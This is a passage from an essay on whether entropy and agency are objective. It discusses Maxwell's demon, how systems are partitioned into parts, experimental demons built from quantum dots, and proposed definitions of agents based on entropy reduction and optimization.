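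Jaynes would accept only part of this. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, he remarks that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, yet it depends on what they know about fish. That is true, and knowledge helps people build filters, but in the argon story, knowing about the two kinds of argon yields no work without the pistons. Pistons formed by accident would yield just as much work with nobody there. Jaynes comes close to admitting this when he says that the greater knowledge in the story corresponds exactly to greater control. The two chemists also read the same amount of heat on the same calorimeter. They disagree only about whether the argon has returned to its original state, which depends on the variables used to describe it.

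In the case of living things, nobody chose the variables. The Earth radiates as much energy into space as it receives from the Sun, but at a lower frequency and therefore in more photons. Life on Earth depends on the energy and frequency of the light and is insensitive to most other details of the waves, such as the exact phase of a photon that lands in the Pacific. For those two variables, the outgoing radiation has much more entropy than the incoming radiation, and organisms live off the difference. Rovelli stresses that this difference depends both on the electromagnetic field and on which of its features affect living things.

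### Thermodynamics as a theory of control

Wallace and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold reach a similar position by looking at what thermodynamics is for. A system in equilibrium doesn't change by itself, so most of the theory concerns changes caused from outside, for instance by pushing a piston. They treat thermodynamics as a control theory, meaning a theory of which changes a given set of operations can produce.

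Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of $\Theta \Delta^{cs}$*, defines entropy directly from such a list. (The Greek letters abbreviate "thermo-dynamics".) If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list, the entropy difference between states $a$ and $b$ is

$$S_{\mathcal{M}}(a \to b) = \sup_{M} \sum_i \frac{Q_i}{T_i}$$

where $Q_i$ is the heat that the system takes in from a reservoir at temperature $T_i$, and the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over every operation $M$ on the list that leads from $a$ to $b$. Let $a$ be separated air and $b$ mixed air, both at 298 K. With only an ordinary piston and a removable wall, no operation takes in any net heat on the way from $a$ to $b$, so the difference is zero. With selective pistons, a slow enough mixing takes in almost 1.27 kJ, and dividing by 298 K gives 4.3 J/K again.

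For Myrvold, the distinction between heat and work also depends on which variables count as manipulable. Work is energy that enters a system through a change in a manipulable variable, and heat is energy that the system exchanges with a reservoir. Fundamental physics does not label any variable as manipulable, so the label "must be added". Myrvold denies that this makes thermodynamics subjective, because a manipulable variable need not be one that people can manipulate. Climate modellers, for example, vary volcanic emissions in their models to find out how much those emissions contribute to warming, although nobody controls volcanoes.

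Myrvold infers that thermodynamics cannot be a fundamental theory. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) disputes this and asks why a theory about manipulations couldn't be fundamental. Even if it could be, someone would still have to explain where the list of manipulations comes from, since a record of every particle in a sealed box doesn't include one.

Wallace argues that the principle that entropy never decreases holds only relative to a coarse-graining, which leaves out the details that the available operations cannot exploit. An agent with finer control can break it. Suppose two boxes of chlorine contain different isotopes. An agent whose operations can tell the isotopes apart will seem to cool the gases by a miracle to someone whose operations can't. The ban on cycles that turn heat from a single bath into work is not relative to any coarse-graining, but a definition of agency that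 relies on lowering entropy depends on the first principle, which is. Wallace also holds that there is no fact about which entropy is correct, only about which one suits a given set of operations.

Robertson and Prunkl discuss the same kind of case with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the equipment to distinguish two gases and Bob does not, so the difference between them isn't a matter of opinion. Robertson and Prunkl accept, though, that relative quantities of this sort are less fundamental than absolute ones. They also report that Philippe Faist and Renato Renner have found mathematical maps for switching between such descriptions, which would do for entropy some of what the transformation rules of relativity do for durations. For air, adding the amounts of oxygen and nitrogen gives the total, but going from the total back to the two amounts takes extra information, such as the fact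 that the sample is ordinary air.

### An entropy for a single state

A more ambitious approach tries to define entropy without choosing macroscopic variables. Charles Bennett proposed using $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a state $x$, as the entropy of that state. A very short program can print a sequence of a million coin tosses that alternates between heads and tails, but for a typical sequence, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself. In 1989 the physicist Wojciech Zurek suggested defining entropy as the sum of the program length for what a measurement has revealed and the Shannon entropy of what remains unknown, which makes entropy depend on measurements.

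Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, prefer a version due to the computer scientist Péter Gács, which replaces the measurement with a fixed coarse-graining. If $x$ is a cell of the coarse-graining and $\pi(x)$ is the cell's volume in the space of microstates, then

$$S(x) = K(x) + \log_2 \pi(x)$$

The first term is the information needed to identify the cell, and the second is the information needed to specify the state within it. When the cells are Boltzmann's macrostates, a few numbers identify each one, so the first term is negligible and the formula gives roughly Boltzmann's entropy. When the cells are tiny and equal in size, the second term is the same for all of them, so their entropies differ only in program length.

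Algorithmic entropy needs no probability distribution. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. A calculation from the fifty-fifty distribution gives half a charge of available work, but the battery is either full or empty, and the algorithmic entropy of its actual state reflects which. They also prove a second law for individual states. Apart from a small constant, the chance that this entropy falls by more than 1,000 bits is below $2^{-1000}$, and 1,000 bits is only about $10^{-20}$ J/K.

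Daniel C uses this to argue that a demon's capacity to do work does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The demon needs free memory, and a bystander doesn't free any by changing their mind about what the memory contains. A bystander who actually learns the contents does gain something useful, but only because their brain, a second physical system, now shares information with the memory.

Algorithmic entropy also helps exclude the red balls. Suppose the box holds a million balls, half of them red. Listing which half of the box each ball is in takes about a million bits. Saying that all the red balls are on the left saves half a million bits, since their positions no longer need to be listed. But a program that uses this shortcut must also specify which balls are red, which takes about a million bits. The program is therefore longer than the plain list, and the red balls' apparent loss of entropy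 disappears. Rovelli's tiny balls don't restore it, because there is one for every possible subset, and naming the right one takes just as many bits.

However, this entropy depends on several choices. One is the computer that runs the programs. Ebtekar and Hutter show that the effect of this choice is limited by the length of the program one computer needs to imitate another. Even if that program were 12 gigabytes long, the entropies for two computers would differ by at most $10^{-12}$ J/K. That is negligible next to the 4.3 J/K for air, but it is about 100 billion bits, more than twelve times the capacity of a one-gigabyte memory. Practical imitation programs are much shorter, but Szilard's engine involves a single bit, so even a small difference between computers would matter. A computer can also be designed with any chosen state built in, so that a very short program prints it. Ebtekar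 and Hutter want to exclude such machines on physical grounds, by requiring the working part of the computer to be small, but they leave a rigorous argument for later work.

The coarse-graining is another choice. Ebtekar and Hutter require it to be Markovian, which means that the present cell fixes the probabilities of future cells and earlier cells add nothing. Whether a coarse-graining meets this condition depends on the dynamics and not on anyone's interests, though when realistic systems approximately meet it is still an open problem. In Jaynes's example, a coarse-graining that ignores the difference between the two kinds of argon can be Markovian as long as there is no Whifnium. Once selective pistons are in place it no longer is, because what happens next depends on where each kind of argon is. The condition therefore responds to physical couplings, as it should according to Rovelli's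 reply. But without the pistons, the coarser and the finer description can both meet the condition, and so does a useless one that puts every microstate into a single cell. One must also choose a convention for writing each cell as a string of symbols, although any standard format will do.

Another difficulty is that no algorithm can compute $K$. Finding a short program for a state proves that its entropy is low, but a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that no algorithm can prove a large lower bound for any particular state. To show that an agent lowered the entropy of something, we would have to show that the entropy was high before. Ebtekar and Hutter can show this for most states drawn from a known probability distribution, but that relies on the distribution that algorithmic entropy was supposed to avoid.

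### Does a coupling presuppose a partition?

None of these examples supports the claim that entropy depends on what a mind knows or believes. Entropy depends on how a system is described, but a physical coupling can often determine which description applies, as the pistons do for air. Entropy then still depends on how one physical system is coupled to another, and so on which two systems we have in mind.

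Rovelli accepts this, and writes that different coarse-grainings represent different possible subsystems. The other defences of objectivity rest on the same assumption, but less explicitly. Robertson and Prunkl derive heat and work from quantum mechanics to show that neither depends on minds. They divide the total energy into the system's energy, its environment's energy and the energy of their interaction. Work comes from changes in the system's energy and heat from the interaction, so the derivation requires a prior division of the world into system and environment. Myrvold represents the walls of a gas container as an external force on the gas, so he also draws the boundary before he introduces entropy.

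Quantum mechanics makes it especially clear that entropy depends on how a system is divided. The state of a whole system can be completely specified while the states of its parts are not, and a part's entropy measures how far its state is from being completely specified. Rovelli argues that, however the state of the whole evolves, there is one way to divide the system so that the parts' entropy starts at zero and then grows, and another so that it ends at zero. The parts may not correspond to any recognizable object, but nothing in the state of the whole rules out these divisions.

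One could avoid favoring any partition by testing all of them. For each candidate subsystem, the laws of motion determine which variables of its surroundings affect it, and one can check whether the entropy of the surroundings falls relative to those variables. This test doesn't involve a mind. But the tiny ball that is attracted to the red balls would pass it. The entropy of the rest of the box falls relative to the variables that affect the ball, even though the ball has negligible mass and does nothing to gather the red balls. The test would therefore also have to require that the subsystem causes the decrease.

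## Does the physics say which part of a device is the demon?

The accounts of Maxwell's demon all start from someone's choice of which variables count as the gas and which as the memory. The feedback step of Szilard's engine, reduced to two bits, is small enough that we can try every possible division.

Let $g$ be the side that the molecule is on and $m$ the state of the memory. A measurement has just made them equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feedback then follows the law

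$$g' = g \oplus m, \qquad m' = m$$

where $\oplus$ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. If both bits were 0, nothing changes. If both were 1, $g$ becomes 0. Either way $g$ ends up at 0, so its entropy falls from one bit to zero, while $m$ keeps its one bit.

Now describe the same two bits with $m$ and a new variable, $u = g \oplus m$, which says whether the molecule and the memory disagree. No detail is lost, because $u$ and $m$ together determine $g$. A line of algebra gives the law for the new variable:

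$$u' = g' \oplus m' = (g \oplus m) \oplus m = u \oplus m$$

This has the same form as the law for $g$. But $u$ starts at 0, since the bits begin equal, and ends up equal to $m$, which is random, so the entropy of $u$ rises from zero to one bit. In this description nothing was put in order. A blank memory $u$ has measured $m$, so the bit that served as the demon's memory is now the bit that the demon measures.

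If we ignore which value of a bit we call 0, the only other way to treat these four states as two bits is to use $g$ and $u$. In this description, the law swaps the values of the two bits.

| Variables | Law | Entropies before | Entropies after | Mutual information | Apparent process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, m | g′ = g⊕m, m′ = m | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 → 0 | Feedback |
| u, m | u′ = u⊕m, m′ = m | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 → 1 | Measurement |
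| g, u | g′ = u, u′ = g | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 → 0 | Swap |

The joint entropy is one bit throughout every row, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three descriptions. The law gives no reason to prefer $g$ or $u$ either. Since $g' = g \oplus m$, $u$ is the value $g$ will have one step later, and any reversible law keeps its form when every variable is replaced by its value one step later. The starting state doesn't settle the choice, because "$g$ and $m$ are random and equal" and "$u$ is 0 and $m$ is random" describe the same state.

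The obvious reply is that $g$ is the position of a molecule and $u$ is only a comparison between two things. That may well be right, but it relies on facts about space that are not part of the law for the two bits.

### Information flow between two parts

Real devices don't measure and act in separate steps. Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, treat two systems, $X$ and $Y$, that run side by side. Each jumps at random among its own states, and the state of either one can change how often the other jumps. They require the pair to be *bipartite*, meaning that $X$ and $Y$ never jump at the same moment. Every change in the mutual information then comes from a jump in one or the other, so its rate of change splits into two *information flows*, $\dot I^X$ and $\dot I^Y$. The second law splits as well:

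$$\frac{dS^X}{dt} + \dot S_r^X - \dot I^X \geq 0, \qquad \frac{dS^Y}{dt} + \dot S_r^Y - \dot I^Y \geq 0$$

Here $S^X$ is the entropy of $X$, and $\dot S_r^X$ is the rate at which the jumps of $X$ raise the entropy of its surroundings. In a steady state, $S^X$, $S^Y$ and the mutual information are all constant, so one flow is the negative of the other. If the jumps of $X$ create information at a rate $\dot I$, then $X$ is measuring and $Y$ is using up what $X$ has measured. $X$ must raise the entropy of its surroundings at least that fast, while $Y$ can lower the entropy of its own surroundings at up to the same rate.

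Unlike mutual information, the flows have a direction, which helps identify the demon from the physics. But the system must already be divided into two parts. For the two bits, the bipartite condition rules out the pair $g$ and $u$, since a swap changes both at once, but the other two pairs satisfy it.

According to *Information Arbitrage in Bipartite Heat Engines* (2023), the condition is nearly universal in this field, although the theory can do without it. Horowitz (2015), in *Multipartite information flow for multiple Maxwell demons*, describes it as a requirement that each system's fluctuations be independent. Physics determines whether a pair of systems meets the condition, but some devices that physicists call demons don't meet it. Horowitz and Esposito mention a design by Mandal and Jarzynski that turns a supply of blank memory into work. It isn't bipartite, and mutual information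 seems to play no significant part in it, much as in the swap.

### A demon made of two dots

Horowitz and Esposito's example consists of two quantum dots, specks of material so small that each holds either one electron or none. The lower dot sits between two leads, and a voltage drives electrons through it from left to right. The upper dot exchanges electrons with its own colder lead. Electrons cannot cross between the dots, but an electron in one repels an electron in the other, so filling both takes an extra energy $U$.

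If the upper dot is much faster than the lower one, it adjusts to every change in the lower dot. Its state affects how easily electrons pass through the left and right junctions, and for some values of $U$ a current runs against the voltage. If the lower dot is the faster one, the device can instead cool the upper dot's lead, and the information flows the other way. So once we have the two dots, their speeds and the other settings determine which one acts as the demon, without anyone having to decide.

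But we can also draw one boundary around both dots. The system inside is then an ordinary thermoelectric device, which uses the flow of heat from the warm leads to the cold one to drive a current. The two information flows cancel, and we can explain the current without a demon.

Strasberg, Schaller and colleagues (2012), in *Thermodynamics of a physical model implementing a Maxwell demon*, had already worked out when such a device looks like a demon. They imagine an experimenter who can count the electrons that pass through the lower dot and knows nothing of the upper one. This person sees a current climb against the voltage and has to add an unexplained term to the second law. The term can be read as pure information only if three things hold:

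- The upper dot reacts much faster than the lower one.
- $U$ is large compared with the thermal energy in the upper dot's lead, so that the upper dot rarely gets the state wrong.
- $U$ is small compared with the thermal energy in the lower dot's leads, so that the upper dot hardly disturbs the lower one's energy.

In the limit of perfect speed and precision, the total entropy production becomes infinite. A pure demon is therefore an idealization that appears when someone leaves half of the device out of the description. However, one dot still tracks the other in the complete description, so the demon is not entirely an illusion.

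Koski, Kutvonen and colleagues (2015), in *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator*, built a device on the same principle. The System, as they call it, is a tiny metal island that electrons enter and leave through two junctions. The demon is a second island nearby, with a single lead. When an electron enters the System's island, the demon's island responds with a positive charge that traps it. When the electron leaves, the demon switches to a negative charge that repels the next one. Every electron therefore has to climb an energy barrier on the way in and on the way out. The energy comes from the thermal motion of the System's electrons, so the System cools.

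The demon can keep up because its junction has a resistance of about 43 kilohms, compared with 580 kilohms for each of the System's junctions. The experiment ran inside a refrigerator at 0.04 kelvin. With 20 microvolts across the System, both of its leads cooled and the demon warmed up. Koski and colleagues put the cooling at about 6 attowatts (an attowatt is $10^{-18}$ watts) and the heat released in the demon at about 19. Around four million electrons crossed per second, and the demon controlled about 52% of them. When the experimenters locked the demon in one state, they could still cool one lead, but never both at once.

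They estimate that the demon generated information at about 25 million nats per second (a nat is 1.44 bits), which would permit more than 20 attowatts of cooling. They based this estimate on the demon's heat rather than on separate observations of the two islands, although their calculations suggest the two methods agree to within 15% at low voltage.

Koski and colleagues write that the System and the demon directly exchange only information, not heat. But energy must still pass between them, because the demon has no voltage source of its own. Its 19 attowatts have to come from the System's side. About 12 come from the voltage source (600 femtoamperes times 20 microvolts) and most of the rest from the heat that the System loses. One can call this energy work instead of heat, but Horowitz and Esposito point out that the energy of two interacting systems can't be divided between them in a unique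 way, so the work that one does on the other has no unique definition.

In their companion study of this design, *Thermodynamics and efficiency of an autonomous on-chip Maxwell's demon*, Kutvonen, Koski and Ala-Nissila (2015) count it as an advantage that the System and the demon "can be clearly identified". People who designed the chip as two islands can identify them, but a program given only the positions of all the electrons and atoms would first have to find the islands.

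### Telling a demon from a lookalike

Heat that flows from cold to hot without outside energy is the classic sign of a demon. Freitas and Esposito (2020), in *Characterizing autonomous Maxwell demons*, show that a few pieces of metal can imitate this sign without a demon.

For example, suppose three identical conductors in a row connect a reservoir at 310 K to one at 300 K, and each conductor carries 1 watt for every kelvin of difference between its ends. On their own, they carry 3.3 watts from hot to cold. The "demon" is two more such conductors. One joins a reservoir at 360 K to the joint nearer the hot end, and the other joins a reservoir at 250 K to the joint nearer the cold end. With the demon attached, the joints settle at 320 K and 290 K, so the 310 K reservoir gains 10 watts and the 300 K reservoir loses 10 watts. The added parts put in 40 watts at one joint and take out 40 at the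 other, so they supply no net energy.

The middle conductor is carrying 30 watts in the normal direction, nine times as much as before. No heat flow has been reversed, and no part of the device has measured anything. The 310 K reservoir gains heat from the 360 K one, and the 300 K reservoir loses heat to the 250 K one. To someone who watches only the original two reservoirs, at 300 K and 310 K, a demon seems to be moving heat from the colder to the hotter.

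Freitas and Esposito suggest a stricter test. If we disconnected all the reservoirs, the system's energy and the demon's energy should each stay constant. The demon may change how often the system exchanges heat with its reservoirs but may not give it any energy, even for a moment. The two heat currents into the system then cancel at every temperature, whereas in the metal circuit they cancel only at carefully chosen ones.

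An experimenter can check this without access to the demon. If the system exchanges energy only with the two reservoirs, any extra heat that comes in from one must soon go out to the other, so over long times the fluctuations in the two currents become almost perfectly opposite. If they don't, something else is exchanging energy with the system. An ordinary conductor between two reservoirs also passes this check, so the check identifies a demon only when the average current also runs backwards.

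Freitas and Esposito take as given which variables belong to the system and which to the demon. To apply their test, someone must also assign the reservoirs to the two sides. They consider the criterion too restrictive, since genuine demons may exchange small amounts of energy with their systems. For electronic devices they propose a version based on charge instead of energy, and they say that the existing experiments, including the on-chip demon, satisfy it.

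### Demons in cells and in random systems

Biologists' favorite candidates for natural demons are molecular motors, proteins that pull cargo around inside cells. No experiment has yet tracked a motor and its cargo at the same time, so it is hard to measure the flows between them. du Buisson, Ehrich and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting for Maxwell's Demon in the Wild*, found a way to use the cargo alone. They call the pair a demon if heat flows on average from the surroundings into one of the two parts, and they estimate the heat flow into the cargo, $\dot Q$, from

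$$\frac{\dot Q}{kT} \approx \frac{2}{\Delta t}\left(1 - \frac{\langle \Delta x^2\rangle_{\text{running}}}{\langle \Delta x^2\rangle_{\text{stopped}}}\right)$$

where $\langle \Delta x^2\rangle$ is the cargo's mean squared displacement over a short time $\Delta t$. If the cargo jitters less with the motor running than with the motor stopped, it is taking in heat.

They tried this definition on simulations of kinesin, a motor that walks along the cell's internal filaments. With only thermal noise, kinesin was a conventional engine across a wide range of realistic settings. When they shook the cargo with extra random forces, like those a living cell may produce, kinesin became a demon once the added noise was nearly as strong as the thermal noise. But the added noise acts like a higher temperature for the cargo. Heat that simply leaked from a hot cargo to a cooler motor would also count as heat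 flowing into the cargo, so this definition seems to admit some of the lookalikes that Freitas and Esposito want to exclude.

*The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) argues, starting from the muscle protein myosin, that demon-like operation is a universal principle of biological molecular machines. The kinesin simulations don't support such a general claim, because in them whether the same motor was a demon depended on the noise around it.

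Leighton (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?*, calculated that a large system with random interactions is unlikely to be a demon. The calculation counts a system as a demon if at least one of its parts takes in heat. For two parts, the chance is one half. For $N$ parts that vary continuously and interact weakly, it falls roughly as $\sqrt{N}\,2^{-N/2}$. For parts with two states each, it falls faster, to about one in a million for six parts. Leighton concludes that large demons can arise only through some process of selection. Stricter definitions would make chance demons even rarer.

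This would be a useful result for a definition of agency, because it would make demons a sign of evolution or design. But Leighton takes the list of parts as given, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. In the simplest continuous model, every variable is subject to noise of the same strength. If we rotate the axes, replacing the variables with weighted mixtures of them, the noise in the new variables is still independent, so they qualify as parts just as well as the old ones.

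In a system of three variables, let $M_{jk}$ be the strength with which variable $k$ acts on variable $j$. Suppose $M_{12} = 1$, $M_{21} = -1$, $M_{13} = M_{31} = 1$, and the rest are zero. By Leighton's formula, the heat flows into the three variables are proportional to $-2$, $-2$ and $0$, so there is no demon. But the heat flow into the mixture $0.38x_2 + 0.92x_3$ is proportional to $+0.41$, so there is a demon.

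With three given variables and random weak couplings, the chance of a demon is at most 44%, and with eleven it is at most 6%. If we are allowed to rotate the axes, the same formula gives a demon with probability one for any odd number of variables, including three and eleven. This is because the one-sided part of the couplings, where two variables act on each other differently, always leaves at least one direction unaffected when the number of variables is odd, and a direction tilted slightly away from that one takes in heat. A demon may therefore be good evidence of selection if it appears in the original variables, but it is very weak evidence if someone searched for variables that would produce one.

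### The same problem in quantum mechanics

Physicists who work on the foundations of quantum mechanics have argued about partitions for two decades, using a case much like the two-bit example. Two qubits (quantum systems with two basic states each) can be *entangled*, meaning the pair's state can't be described by giving a state for each qubit. Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd ask in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced* whether entanglement is a property of the pair or of the way we divide it.

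They take four states that are as entangled as two qubits can be and relabel them by two other properties. One is whether the qubits match, which is the variable $u$, and the other is a plus or minus sign in the quantum state, which has no classical counterpart. Relative to these properties, the four states aren't entangled, while some states that were unentangled now are. Swapping the two qubits creates no entanglement under the usual division, but it is maximally entangling under the new one.

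Zanardi and colleagues conclude that the available interactions and measurements determine how a system divides into subsystems. A set of properties counts as a subsystem if we can control it without disturbing the others, and if the subsystems together account for everything that can happen. In some designs for quantum computers, it is easier to control the interaction between two electron spins than either spin separately, so a division that doesn't treat each spin as a subsystem may be more practical. But a complete physical record doesn't specify which operations are available, just as it doesn't specify Myrvold's list of manipulations.

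Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, try to do without such a list. They call the usual division into system and environment "a human convenience" and want to derive it from the *Hamiltonian*, the mathematical object that determines a quantum system's energy and how the system changes over time. Their procedure searches possible divisions for one in which the system behaves almost classically, meaning that some of its states stay nearly unentangled with the environment and some position-like variable stays sharply defined and moves predictably.

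They tested this on two oscillators coupled through their positions. They started from the familiar division, with one oscillator in each part, and changed it in random steps. The familiar division scored best. This is encouraging, but the test compared the known answer only with alternatives reached from it, and the sizes of the two parts were fixed in advance. For most Hamiltonians, no division behaves classically. The two oscillators were also identical, so the procedure identifies a division but not which part to call the system.

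Cristi Stoica argues that no such program can fully succeed. The theorem in Stoica (2021), *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, concerns any rule that derives a division from the Hamiltonian and the quantum state alone. Applying the rule to the state of the world today and to its state tomorrow gives two divisions. If the division is useful for describing change, the two states must relate differently to their respective divisions. Running tomorrow's division back in time by one day gives a second division of today's world. Because the Hamiltonian is the same on both days, this second division fits the rule as well as the first, but it relates differently to today's state. The rule therefore doesn't give a unique answer. The same method produced $u$, which is tomorrow's $g$ used to describe today.

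In 2025 Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed a counterexample, a rule that does yield a unique division. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that their rule works by fixing an infinite set of numbers that describe how entangled the parts are. Because entanglement changes over time, either the numbers have to change in a prearranged way, or someone has to fix them at one special moment, or the rule contradicts experiments. Stoica compares this to "deriving" the mass of the electron by writing in its value.

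The argument is convincing against anyone who starts with only a Hamiltonian and a state. It is weaker for the sealed box of particles, because the file lists positions, which Stoica's opponents give up. Carral, Garay and Vidotto (2023), in *On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems*, likewise hold that a quantum theory has to specify its observables as well as its dynamics. Given the positions, we can ask whether the physics gives any reason to choose $g$ over $u$.

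### What could favor one partition

Forces between particles depend on how far apart they are. If the molecule and the memory are in different places, things near the molecule respond to $g$ and things near the memory respond to $m$, but hardly anything responds to $u$ alone. Locality would also exclude the list of red balls scattered through a box. Locality is the best general reason to prefer ordinary parts, but it leaves many candidates, since any region of space is as local as any other of the same size. In the two-dot device, for example, one could draw the demon's boundary around the upper dot alone or around the dot and its lead.

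Locality also doesn't count against $u$ quite as strongly as it first appears to. In the on-chip demon, at the setting where it works best, the electrical energy depends only on whether the two islands hold the same number of electrons, which is $u$. If we chose the variable that matters most to the energy, we would wrongly choose $u$.

The chip's dynamics give a better answer. The chip has four states, and electrons jump in or out of one island at a time. A jump in either the System or the demon changes that part's bit and also changes $u$. So if we use $u$ as one of our two variables, some jumps change both variables at once, whichever bit we pair it with. Only the division into System and demon is bipartite. The two-bit example didn't single out one division because $m$ never changed, but in the chip both bits change, so the physics does. The direction of the information flow then identifies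 the demon.

This depends on the chip having distinct states. In Leighton's continuous model with equal noise, rotated variables satisfy the same condition, so the tie remains. We also had to start with the four states, which are a very coarse description of two pieces of metal. They have some physical basis, since at such low temperatures the islands rarely have enough energy to hold any other number of electrons.

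Weak coupling is another possible criterion. If two parts interact only slightly, each has an energy of its own, as Freitas and Esposito's test requires. But weakness comes in degrees, and a search for the weakest coupling would tend to find parts that don't interact at all, so neither could be a demon acting on the other.

Stable records might also help identify the demon. A memory has to keep its state while the demon uses it, and light that bounces off a molecule carries away many records of the molecule's position. Carroll and Singh expect such redundant records to make the classical division more robust, though they leave the matter for later work. In the two-bit example, stability alone doesn't determine whether $m$'s partner is $g$ or $u$, because $m$ is perfectly stable either way. The on-chip demon has no lasting memory, since its single bit has to change every time an electron enters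 or leaves the System. A definition that required stable records would therefore exclude one of the few Maxwell's demons that anyone has built.

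## Is lowering entropy locally enough to make a system an agent?

In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained why an organism can keep going for years while a machine left to itself soon runs down. Everything an organism does produces entropy, and if that entropy stayed inside, the organism would soon reach equilibrium, which is death. It stays alive by eating highly ordered matter and returning it in a degraded form. Schrödinger called this feeding on "negative entropy".

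In a note to the chapter, Schrödinger conceded to the physicist F. Simon that nobody can live on coal, even though coal and the oxygen to burn it are also highly ordered. The energy in food matters too, and organisms get rid of surplus entropy by giving off heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, which raises the entropy of a room at 20 °C by about 0.34 J/K every second.

One simple definition of an agent is any system that lowers entropy, either its own or that of something nearby. The definition doesn't need to mention that the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least as much, because the second law already ensures this.

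### Freezing water

Schrödinger's chapter also contains the rule for calculating the entropy change in a counterexample, freezing water. When a solid melts, its entropy rises by the heat of fusion divided by the melting temperature. For a mole of water (18 grams), that is 6.01 kJ divided by 273 K, or 22 J/K, and the water loses the same amount when it freezes. If air at −10 °C absorbs the heat, the air gains almost 23 J/K, so total entropy rises, as the second law requires.

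The water loses about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ bits of entropy as it freezes, or nearly four per molecule. A Maxwell's demon with an empty gigabyte of memory would have to fill it about 300 trillion times to remove that much entropy. But the freezing water doesn't sense anything or steer toward anything.

The five test cases don't support the definition either. A one-kilogram rock that cools from 27 °C to 17 °C in the evening loses about 27 J/K of entropy, so the definition would count it as an agent. The thermostat switches on a heater, and warming the air in a small room from 15 °C to 20 °C raises the air's entropy by roughly 600 J/K, so the definition would exclude the thermostat.

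We could exclude the rock and the puddle by requiring what Schrödinger had in mind, a system that keeps producing and exporting entropy. The bacterium does this, but so do the refrigerator and the hurricane. Energy Philosophy's *What is Thermodynamic 'Negative Entropy'?* also asks whether Schrödinger's mechanism differs from the one in any other system that needs energy to maintain its order.

A similar problem affects Rod Swenson's more recent theory, which describes organisms as flow structures that maintain themselves by dissipating energy. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami argue in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that this theory cannot yet distinguish an organism from a Bénard cell, a pattern of convection in a fluid heated from below. But they note that an organism doesn't always use up the nearest source of energy as fast as it can. It can store energy and slow its own dissipation,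 whereas a hurricane cannot store warm water. That seems like a real difference, but regulating a rate means responding to something, and the definition so far includes only amounts of entropy.

Lowering entropy isn't necessary for agency either. Someone who shuffles a new pack of cards is acting on purpose, and raises the entropy of their order from zero to about 226 bits.

### Work cycles and reproduction

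In a short piece for Edge, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman observes that physics has only happenings and no doings, although we readily say that a bacterium swims up a glucose gradient to get food. He tentatively proposes that an "autonomous agent" must be able to reproduce and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. In a work cycle, a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, some of it as work, and returns to its starting state, as the gas in Szilard's engine does.

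The two conditions are much more restrictive together than separately, and only one of the five test cases, the bacterium, meets both. Fire spreads, which is a loose kind of reproduction, but it doesn't run a cycle. A refrigerator runs a cycle but doesn't reproduce, and neither does a hurricane, which works somewhat like a heat engine.

Kauffman was not sure of this answer, and reproduction does seem to be the wrong requirement to add. If a drug stops *E. coli* from dividing, the cell can still swim toward sugar. Swimming takes seconds and division takes at least about 20 minutes, and it would be odd if the swimming counted as an action only because the cell could divide later. The work cycle is also subject to Myrvold's point that the difference between heat and work depends on which variables count as manipulable.

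### Hitting a small target

A different amendment starts from the fact that agents bring about particular results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to measure this in bits. It needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and some way of counting them. If the outcome is $x$, then

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

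Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes two bits of optimization power, because two of the eight are at least that good.

Yudkowsky explains the connection to entropy with a switch that decides whether the world survives. Someone who doesn't know the switch's position can force it into the right one, but this moves at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps into a photon that flies off into space. Total entropy doesn't fall, but the entropy of the things people care about does, because nobody cares about the photon. Preferences therefore act as a coarse-graining by separating a few important variables from everything else, and Yudkowsky adds that without this separation the second law would make optimization impossible.

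We then need to know whose preferences to use. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion. If a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, the tosses would count as 30 bits of optimization relative to its preferences. Similarly, if we rank ice above liquid water, the freezing puddle counts as an enormous amount of optimization.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to attribute preferences to something only if doing so shortens our description of what happens, even after we count the description of the preferences, and only if no better description leaves preferences out. He calls this criterion more epistemic than physical, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention its goals. By that standard, someone with the complete file of the sealed box and unlimited computing power might find no optimizers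 in it.

The choice of how to count outcomes causes a similar problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the plain count with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. In the discussion below it, one commenter objects that finding the right default is the entire problem. We have to know that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert before we can say how much optimization it took. The commenter also doubts that a measure built on probabilities can describe the world itself, since probabilities seem to belong to our picture of the world.

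### Robust movement toward a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* without referring to preferences or dividing the system into agent and environment. Such a system tends to move from a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone shoves it. A sealed chamber containing builders and bricks also qualifies, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. A satellite does not qualify, because a push puts it permanently into a different orbit.

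Flint also excludes rocks, because a rock holds together but doesn't move from a wide range of configurations into a narrow one. The other four test cases seem to qualify if we include their surroundings, although the hurricane qualifies only for a few days. Unfortunately, so does the freezing puddle. Almost any arrangement of the liquid turns to ice in cold air, and if someone melts a corner, it freezes again.

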